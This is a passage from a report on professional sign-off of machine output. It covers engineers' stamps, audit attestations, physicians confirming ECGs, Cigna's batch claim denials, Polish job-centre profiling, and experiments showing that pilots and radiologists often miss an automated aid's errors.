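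North Carolina's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) went further in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. It calls for engineers to be involved while the work is in progress, control all the data that goes into the AI, and keep detailed records. They must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Read strictly, this prevents engineers from using AI for anything they could not do without it, but the board does not require them to repeat each calculation themselves.

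The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the state boards belong, adopted a position in 2025 that calls for independent checks of AI output before anyone uses it. In January 2026 the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees. The board's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) notes that the position is not part of Idaho law, and that engineers increasingly use AI to produce plans and technical analyses. Canadian regulators are also issuing guidance. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports the use of AI and says it is already part of members' practice.

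Enforcement is at an early stage. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposed that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly, and whether they took full responsibility for the output. Cornett recommended that firms start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence before using it on anything an engineer will seal, and warned investigators to expect inconsistent rules for some time.

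Texas, North Carolina and NCEES set no limit on how much AI-assisted work one engineer may stamp, which mattered less when drawings took weeks to produce. The ACEC Research Institute also expects that as AI output gets more accurate, the remaining errors will be harder to notice.

### The industrial exemption

Most US engineers have no licence and don't stamp any work, largely because the industrial exemption lets companies do engineering in-house without a licensed engineer in charge. NSPE counted 53 states and territories that allow some form of licensing exemption, including 16 states with one for public utilities. According to a common account repeated in Golden (2017), *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, legislators accepted the industrial exemption to soften industry's opposition to the licensing laws. Many states later widened their exemptions. Engineers employed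 by the federal government are also generally outside state licensing law. Wyoming, where licensing began, exempts them in its current law (Wyoming Legislature, *Practice of Professional Engineering and Professional Land Surveying*).

The mechanical engineers' society, ASME, has defended the industrial exemption for companies that have proper insurance and internal safeguards. *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement from its public affairs arm, argues that such companies have their own strong reasons to make safe products, and that requiring separate licences in many states would burden engineers without making anyone safer. NSPE disagrees. In 2015 it recommended phasing out industrial exemptions, and its *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) goes further and recommends eliminating licensure exemptions altogether.

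An accident in Massachusetts in September 2018 cast doubt on the case for internal safeguards. Columbia Gas was replacing an old main in the Merrimack Valley. The regulators that controlled the gas supply relied on pressure readings from sensing lines attached to that main. When a crew disconnected the main, its pressure fell, the regulators opened fully to compensate, and high-pressure gas flowed into a low-pressure system. The resulting fires and explosions damaged 131 structures, killed one person and sent at least 21 to hospital.

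The plans had been through an internal review, and two departments had approved them. But the field engineer who prepared them had no licence, had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensing lines, and knew little about why the lines mattered. A third department had maps of the lines but did not review the plans, because the field engineer did not think the project affected that department. Until about four years earlier, the company had also posted a technician to monitor the pressure during this kind of work. It gave investigators no reason for stopping.

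The NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) concluded that review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. But a licensed engineer without the maps might have approved the same plans, and the department with the maps might have caught the mistake without a seal.

Massachusetts changed its law within four months to require a stamp on gas company plans that could pose a material risk to public safety, and left a state department to decide which plans those were (Massachusetts Legislature, 2018). The rules took until September 2021, according to ACEC/MA, the state's engineering firms' association. APGA (2019), the national association of publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that someone with the right knowledge should approve safety-critical drawings but objected that a licence is not the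 only proof of such knowledge.

According to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020), the NTSB asked 31 other states to require the seal on utility drawings, and their governors received letters requesting an update within 90 days. Federal agencies have also extended the mandate. Golden mentions a rule, issued after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout, that requires a professional engineer to certify some changes to a well's casing and cement.

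### The auditor's opinion

Many American companies had their accounts audited voluntarily before any federal law required it. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies that offered shares to the public include accounts certified by an independent accountant, and a 1934 law let the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require the same in annual reports. At a Senate hearing on the 1933 bill, a senator asked who audited the auditors, and Arthur Carter, who represented New York's accountants, answered that their conscience did.

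Neither law specified what an accountant had to do before signing. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Its auditors had examined the paperwork but not the stock in the warehouses. The profession responded in 1939 by requiring auditors to observe stocktaking and to confirm debts with the customers who supposedly owed them.

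An auditor's signed opinion is called an attestation. In a financial audit, it gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no errors or fraud large enough to matter to an investor. The partner in charge plans the work and supervises a team that does most of the testing, a role similar to an engineer's responsible charge. A qualified reviewer from outside the team must examine the main judgements before the firm can issue its opinion. The firm signs the report, but since 2017 US audit firms have had to name the partner in a public filing.

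After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a second attestation from auditors, in addition to their opinion on the financial statements. Under Section 404, managers must assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment, and the auditor must give an opinion on those controls. The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors regularly find that audit firms signed opinions without enough evidence.

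The attestation on controls was expensive, and smaller companies fought it. Larger companies began complying in late 2004, but the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest. In 2010 Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, before they had ever had to comply. A 2012 law exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million. An auditor still has to sign the accounts of all these companies.

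Automation has changed the evidence behind an auditor's opinion more than the opinion itself. Auditors traditionally tested samples. If 5% of a company's invoices were wrong, the chance that 60 chosen at random would all be right is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a clean sample of 60 is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Software can now compare every invoice with the matching order and delivery record.

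Testing every entry makes rare errors easier to find, but it checks only whether the records agree with one another. The false records at McKesson & Robbins did agree, because the people committing the fraud had written them all. Testing every entry also creates a backlog. If software flags 2% of a million entries, somebody has to account for 20,000 of them, which would take more than 1,600 hours at five minutes each.

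In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover software-assisted audit analysis, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses software to flag suspicious items must investigate whether they indicate misstatements or control failures, and evaluate whether the electronic information used in the analysis is reliable. The standard audit report still describes examining evidence "on a test basis", even when software has examined the whole ledger.

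### The physician's signature

Most US states were licensing physicians by the end of the nineteenth century, and the Supreme Court upheld licensing in 1889. The 1951 law on prescription drugs allows pharmacists to dispense them only when a licensed practitioner has prescribed them. For controlled drugs such as opioids, federal rules also require the practitioner to issue the prescription for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice.

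The electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is the oldest large-scale case of physicians confirming a machine's reading. Around 1960, researchers wrote programs to interpret ECGs, and by the 1980s many ECG machines printed a diagnosis with the recording. Hospital systems commonly mark these reports "unconfirmed" until a physician approves or corrects them. In 2007 the main US cardiology societies recommended that a physician review every computer report.

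Payment rules create much of the pressure to keep physicians involved. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays separately for interpreting an ECG only if the physician provides a complete written report, like one a specialist would prepare. A note in the patient's record saying the ECG was normal is not enough. Physicians may still adopt the computer's wording, so a paid claim doesn't prove that anyone studied the tracing.

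Congress briefly removed this incentive. In 1992 Medicare stopped paying separately for ECG interpretations that accompanied an office visit. It resumed these payments in 1994, by which time computers had been reading ECGs for three decades.

### Where regulators removed the signature

In several areas of medicine, a machine's result now takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. Routine laboratory results were among the earliest examples. Technologists used to review each result before releasing it, but since the 1990s laboratories have let software release results that pass certain rules. The software checks whether a result is within preset limits, whether it has changed implausibly since the patient's last test, and whether the instrument reported a fault. US accreditation rules require the laboratory to test this procedure and its director to approve it, so the director now signs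 the rules for releasing results instead of the individual results.

Cervical screening was divided between technologists and pathologists before it was automated. Under US federal rules, a pathologist must confirm and sign for slides that show certain cell changes, while a trained technologist may report a normal slide alone. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, a system that ranks slides by how likely they are to be abnormal and clears the lowest-ranked ones with no human review. Technologists no longer had to review every slide, but pathologists still had to sign for those with the specified cell changes.

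The clearest case of software replacing a specialist's reading is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the retina, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. In the developer's test of 900 people at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest.

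With a detection rate of 87%, the software misses about one case in eight, and no specialist looks at the images from patients it clears. This risk is more acceptable because the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so their realistic alternative to the software was often no examination at all.

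The table includes three later or smaller steps: an insulin pump that adjusts doses by itself, European certification of ChestLink, software that reports normal chest X-rays, and Utah's pilot for prescription renewals.

| Task without prior human review | Start | Limits on the machine | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing routine laboratory results | 1990s | Only results that pass rules approved by the laboratory's director | Review results that fail any rule |
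| Clearing cervical slides, US | 1998 | No more than 25% of slides | Screen the rest, and examine some of them twice |
| Adjusting background insulin, US | 2016 | At first, only people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 or over | Prescribe the pump; patients enter their meals |
| Screening for diabetic retinopathy, US | 2018 | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy; a specified camera | Examine every patient whom the software refers |
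| Reporting normal chest X-rays, EU | 2022 | Only images in which the software is highly confident of finding nothing abnormal | Report all other images |
| Renewing prescriptions, Utah | Planned under the 2026 pilot | Only drug categories that have passed the physician-review phase | Review a sample afterwards |

### Whole mandates survive, and exemptions grow

These histories suggest that legislators and regulators rarely abolish a signature mandate but do exempt narrow, low-risk parts of the work. The first half of that generalisation fits every case here. Flight engineers became hard to justify once automation had taken over their tasks, but a signature also establishes who is responsible for the result, and that still has to be settled when software improves. Legislators passed Wyoming's law to keep unqualified people from doing engineering, not to check machines, and computers gave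 them no reason to change their minds.

The second half needs more qualification, though the medical exemptions mostly fit it. In screening, the machine is usually allowed to clear normal cases alone, while a person handles anything that looks abnormal. This saves the most labour, because most cases are normal, but it also means that a missed disease is unlikely to be noticed soon. The cap on cervical slides and the repeat screening for retinopathy limit the damage from such misses.

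However, some exempt medical devices carry serious risks. An automated external defibrillator reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and decides whether a shock is appropriate, with no physician present. A wrong decision can be fatal, but the patient may die before a physician arrives. An insulin pump can also cause serious harm, but no physician could approve a dose every five minutes. Regulators seem to have compared the machine with the care patients would otherwise get, which did not always include a specialist's judgement.

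Outside medicine, the exemptions are broad and not clearly limited to low-risk work. The industrial exemption is one reason nearly three-quarters of US engineers can work without a licence, and it depends more on who employs the engineer than on what could go wrong. The Merrimack Valley plans were exempt even though a mistake in them could blow up houses. The auditing exemption covers small companies, which have less money at stake than large ones but also fewer staff to check one another's work. Cost and lobbying produced both exemptions, and neither depended on proof that a machine could do the signer's job.

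Sign-off requirements also expand, usually after a disaster. California, Texas and Massachusetts all required an engineer's stamp on more work after people died, and Congress required auditors to attest to companies' controls after Enron. Even then, legislators often set a threshold. Massachusetts required a stamp only on gas plans that could pose a material risk, and Congress soon dropped the attestation requirement for the smallest companies.

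Where a person no longer signs each result, someone else usually takes responsibility in advance. A laboratory director is responsible for the rules for releasing results, and the company behind IDx-DR chose to carry malpractice insurance for its software's diagnoses. Taking responsibility this way adds little work as volume rises, since one approval can cover a million results. The original approval also becomes far more important, because a mistake in a release rule affects every result released under it.

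## Workplace records: how long signers spend and how often they refuse

Laws that require a signature rarely set a minimum time for reading what the signer approves. Timestamps, internal spreadsheets and inspectors' findings give some idea of how much checking people do in practice. Judges who approve search warrants make a good baseline, because no machine has made the decision before they review the request.

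### Judges and search warrants

Police in the United States generally need a judge's approval to search a home. The judge reads an officer's sworn statement, called an affidavit, and decides whether it shows probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In Utah, officers submit affidavits electronically, and the system records when the judge opens each one and makes a decision. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used these timestamps to study 33,465 reviews from March 2017 to January 2020.

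| Outcome | Reviews | Median time | Fastest tenth took at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s | 57 s |
| Judge denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s | 2 min 33 s |
| Officer withdrew | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s | 30 s |

Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, not counting withdrawn ones. Officers resubmitted most of the refused applications and got them approved. If they had fixed a real defect before resubmitting, the final approval rate makes the judges' review look weaker than it was. But some officers may have resubmitted without fixing anything, and officers submitted one application 17 times.

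Many approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit, even at 650 words a minute. In the raw data, affidavit length and review time were barely correlated (0.069). After the researchers controlled for warrant type, judge and district, 600 extra words went with about one extra minute, still more than twice the usual adult reading speed. Affidavits contain a lot of standard wording that a judge can reasonably skip, but the results changed little when the researchers removed it.

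Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. In principle a denial should be quicker, because a judge can refuse as soon as one required element is missing but has to find all of them before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges expect to approve, and that they finish quickly if everything looks normal.

Utah's judiciary disputes the study. In a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant, and that it had told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because the study's three-minute figure is a median. Its mean was about nine minutes, even without the 17 most extreme cases, because a few reviews stayed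 open for hours. The clock also keeps running if a judge opens an affidavit and then takes a phone call, so the median is the better guide to a typical review.

Nobody knows how long a proper review should take. The researchers could not read the refused applications because the state had not kept them, but they read a sample of approved ones and found some where the review had clearly failed. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application and others fewer than 80%. The judge on call takes whatever arrives during the shift, so judges in a district should see a similar mix over time. Either the lenient judges approve too much or the strict ones refuse too much, though chance could explain some of the gap for judges who saw few applications.

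Electronic filing doesn't seem to be the reason for the speed. A 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. Before software was involved, signers apparently spent a few minutes on each item and refused several percent of them.

### Cigna's batch denials

At the US health insurer Cigna, software made the first decision and doctors signed much faster. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

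Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the codes on a physician's bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for certain tests and treatments. If they match, Cigna pays automatically, and if not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company. Former employees said that medical directors signed denials of these claims in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

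Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The requirement used to protect patients with small bills, because a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process and Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. At four minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months. With PxDx, doctors still signed the denials, but Cigna avoided nearly all of that cost and could refuse claims it had previously paid. In 2014 it added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, expecting to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

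Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a rebuttal that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software rather than AI or an algorithm, and said that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it happens after treatment. According to an undated Cigna fact sheet, the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures and pays 94% of the claims automatically, and physicians can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. In its answer to a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about 1.2-second reviews but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

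The documents do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals are a poor guide because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose vitamin D test had confirmed a deficiency, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed an earlier test to document one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

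Cigna's doctors had reasons to hurry even when they had minutes rather than seconds for a review. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) described a separate process in which nurses recommended denials and medical directors made the final decision. A monthly dashboard listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Debby Day, a medical director until 2022, said that some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on, a habit known inside the company as "click and close". Day read the files and found mistakes. In one case, a nurse had recommended against paying for a neck scan when the patient had injured a hip.

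Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required a productivity score of at least 70%. The reporters could reproduce the scores of 87% of the doctors by multiplying each doctor's cases by the time allotted for them and dividing by the hours worked. That formula gave no credit for catching an error, which took extra time. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said that it forbids rubber-stamping, that the four minutes was an average rather than a limit, and that pay did not depend on handling times. However, Day's manager had written in 2019 that case volume was a factor in raises and bonuses. Day had the information and the authority to refuse, but using them put her job at risk.

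### The lawsuit and the new laws

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its medical directors did decide. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

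This ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. No court has yet found that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. The judge also dismissed the PxDx complaints of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna had produced evidence that the process never handled their claims and they had no evidence that it did. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. The court's schedule put the trial in November 2027.

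California law already allowed only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, but an insurer could claim to comply by having a doctor sign. SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, makes that harder. It prohibits AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying care on those grounds, and it requires the reviewing professional to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Under this wording, it matters less whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement.

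Neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to test whether their doctors catch mistakes. Federal law also generally overrides state insurance laws for health plans that employers fund themselves, and many people whose claims Cigna administers belong to such plans.

### Clerks in Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software then calculated a score from 24 questions, eight of which it filled in from existing records. According to HIIG, a German research institute, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile lost access to most of the regular programmes and had no right of appeal, so their main protection was the counsellor's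 power to change the result.

Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to labour ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, although 49.3% of counsellors had made at least one change. Some counsellors seem to have made a disproportionate share of the changes. If every counsellor had profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, and changes had occurred at random, about three-quarters of counsellors would have made at least one.

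Counsellors could accept the profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it registered every change. Counsellors had little time to argue against the computer's result, since the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. *How context matters* (2025) notes that earlier research on oversight had concentrated on people's cognitive limitations. These obstacles came from how the ministry had organised the work.

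The override rate leaves out much of the counsellors' influence, because they also decided which answers to enter, and the ministry's statistics did not count those decisions as overrides. The software listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" for those with poor hygiene. Not every override corrected the software, either. Under the training materials, counsellors could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed inconsistent with the answers.

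The ministry defended the tool as more objective than counsellors' judgement, but refused to disclose how the scoring worked until a court ruled against it in 2016. Poland stopped using the tool in 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020), after the Constitutional Tribunal objected to its legal basis. The published figures do not show how many people the software put in the wrong profile.

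### What inspectors find in signed audits

Records of speed and refusals don't show whether the signer did the job properly. Audit inspections come closer, because inspectors review the evidence behind opinions that firms have already signed. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. In its 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits it reviewed across all inspected firms were seriously deficient, down from 46% the year before. For the US practices of the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

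The partner in charge and an outside reviewer had already approved each of these audits. The PCAOB deliberately picks many of the riskier audits and concentrates on their hardest parts, so the inspectors' results don't mean that 39% of all audits are deficient. Audit firms also point out, correctly, that a company's accounts can be right even when the audit lacks evidence, as when an auditor checks too little at an honest company with competent bookkeepers.

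Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, examined how the six largest UK firms approve automated tools, including some that use AI, before their auditors may use them. It reported in June 2025 that the firms tracked how often auditors used the tools but did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. A firm claiming that automation had improved its audits would therefore have had little systematic evidence, though the finding doesn't show that the tools make audits worse.

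### Green's criticisms and his alternative

The records from Cigna and Poland fit Green's pessimistic view of policies that require human oversight. He surveyed 41 policies, including laws, official guidance, and documents on risk-assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. The least demanding restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so they allow decisions to which a person contributes very little. Others emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and the strictest require meaningful human input.

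Green doubts that people can do what these policies expect, and he also objects that frontline staff end up taking the blame for flawed algorithms. Something similar happened at Cigna, a private company outside his survey. Its denial letters carried the name of a doctor who, according to former employees, had not looked at the file. Bank employees once signed foreclosure affidavits in much the same way, without checking them.

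Green proposes institutional oversight rather than having governments drop human oversight and trust the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it plans to rely on people to catch errors, it would have to provide evidence that they can. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval.

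In Poland, this would have forced the ministry to defend its scoring before job centres used it, instead of after a court case. It might also have exposed the missing category for homeless people. But people reviewing the whole system cannot notice that a counsellor has misunderstood one person's answer, so somebody would still have to handle individual mistakes. The proposal also works only if the reviewers are more careful than the officials they replace as the main safeguard, and they may not be.

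### Low override rates and accurate machines

A low override rate might mean that the machine is usually right. If Poland's software had put 0.6% of people in the wrong profile, counsellors who changed 0.58% could have corrected nearly all of its mistakes. If it had misplaced 10%, they could have corrected at most about 6% of its mistakes. The same uncertainty applies to the high approval rates for AI coding agents.

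More overrides can make decisions worse. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms predict some outcomes more accurately than public servants do. When there are only two possible answers, a person who overrules the machine improves the results only if they are right in more than half of the disagreements. If a clerk is right in 40 of every 100 disagreements, the overrides fix 40 errors and introduce 60. An employer who saw this pattern would have good reason to discourage overrides, and the resulting low override rate would reflect good management.

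This is a serious objection to judging a sign-off by its override rate, but it does little to defend Cigna's sign-off. The software may have compared the codes perfectly, but the doctor had to decide whether the treatment was medically necessary, which can depend on facts the codes leave out. Van Terheyden's bill failed the code check even though the test was justified. More accurate code matching would not have helped him, but a doctor who read the file might have seen that the test was justified.

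Even if every denial had been correct, the doctors' signatures would have contributed almost nothing to that accuracy. An accurate machine makes a careless sign-off less harmful, but the sign-off still isn't a real review. The remaining argument for keeping a person there is that they might catch rare failures, such as an employee deleting a valid diagnosis from the list by mistake. A doctor who approves 50 denials in ten seconds would be unlikely to notice such an error.

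## Controlled experiments: whether signers catch a machine's mistakes

Nobody knows what share of the software's mistakes the signers at Cigna and in Poland's job centres caught. In an experiment, researchers can measure the share caught by planting errors or by choosing cases whose answers they know. They can also give the same cases to people working without the machine, to see how many of its mistakes a person would have avoided.

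### Students and pilots with a faulty aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a late-1990s experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulator. They steered with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was highly reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges and map were always right.

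Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The 65% has no baseline because the group without the aid received no instructions.

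Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events. On the 88 it handled correctly, they responded correctly about 94% of the time, against 82% for students without it. So an employer could reasonably install such an aid. But someone whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes needs to do well on the other 12 events, and students with the aid did much worse on those of the 12 that allow a comparison.

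The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the machine doesn't explain the result very well. They may have seen the contrary reading and dismissed it, or they may never have looked. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed the other engine failing. These students had both readings in view and knew how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly failed to look. If so, contrary evidence in a file gives little protection unless something makes the signer open it.

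Airline pilots also followed a false warning, though they have far more training and more to lose than the students who took part in these studies for course credit. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five other signs to check for an engine fire. The warning system then reported a fire that the other signs did not confirm. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

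That test had no comparison group, but another simulator study in the same article did. Of the crews whose checklists automatically sensed the aircraft's condition, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Signers may also miss errors because they have lost the skills needed to find them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out routine requests but did not point out problems.

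Most of the 16 pilots could still fly well by hand, although only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off. They had more trouble with the mental work. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one finished without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.

The researchers also secretly disabled the failure alerts for some instruments and then made those instruments fail. Pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. All 16 commented on a faulty altimeter, yet only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight set it off at least four times. A reviewer who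 senses something odd in a machine's output can also fail to investigate it.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. The study can't establish this because it had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft and no earlier scores for these pilots, so some of them may never have been good at diagnosing unfamiliar faults. The sample was also small, though John Hansman, an aviation researcher, told Inside Science that 16 pilots was reasonable given the cost of such simulators. There is now some evidence of similar skill loss among endoscopists who work with AI.

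### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms by how suspicious they look, using a standard scale called BI-RADS. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

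| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still misgraded over half of the mammograms. This evidence gives some support for requiring a senior person's signature, but little reason to be confident that the senior person will catch a given error.

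The researchers acknowledged the study's main weakness, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. They did not have anyone read the mammograms without suggestions, so they could not tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misgraded anyway.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), a University of Nottingham experiment, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers knew the right answers from biopsies or three years of follow-up. They had chosen 14 cancers that the system missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm, so they didn't need to invent any errors.

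When reading alone, the median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers, or about ten. With the AI, the median fell to 39%, or between five and six. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44 instead of 0.47), which fits the idea that people look less hard when the machine has marked nothing.

False alarms did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. The low unaided figure suggests that cases the AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people. But readers in a test full of cancers probably raise more alarms than they would at work.

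Ten readers is a small sample. All of them did the unaided round first, so something other than the AI may have changed in those six weeks. The researchers also set the share of cancers that the AI missed at 35% so that they could study its mistakes.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan study that tested subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the investigators secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. Readers followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. This rate is lower than the failure rates in Dratsch's experiment, but the two measure different things, because a radiologist can ignore the AI's wrong grade and still choose another wrong one.

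AI can improve average performance even if it makes people worse at catching its errors. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a Dutch eye-tracking study, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. According to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*, the study included 12 radiologists and 150 cases, and half of the cases had cancer.

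Some arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Suppose the AI misses a share m of cancers, and that seeing its output lowers a reader's detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham. Overall detection then improves only if the reader's detection of the remaining cancers rises by more than

32 × m / (1 − m) percentage points.

If the AI misses 10% of cancers, a gain of about 4 points on the others is enough to offset the reader's loss on the ones it misses. If it misses 35%, the gain has to be about 17 points. A hospital with an accurate system may therefore be right to use it, but its radiologists will still catch fewer of the cancers the system misses than they would without it.

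### Experts who give the machine too little weight

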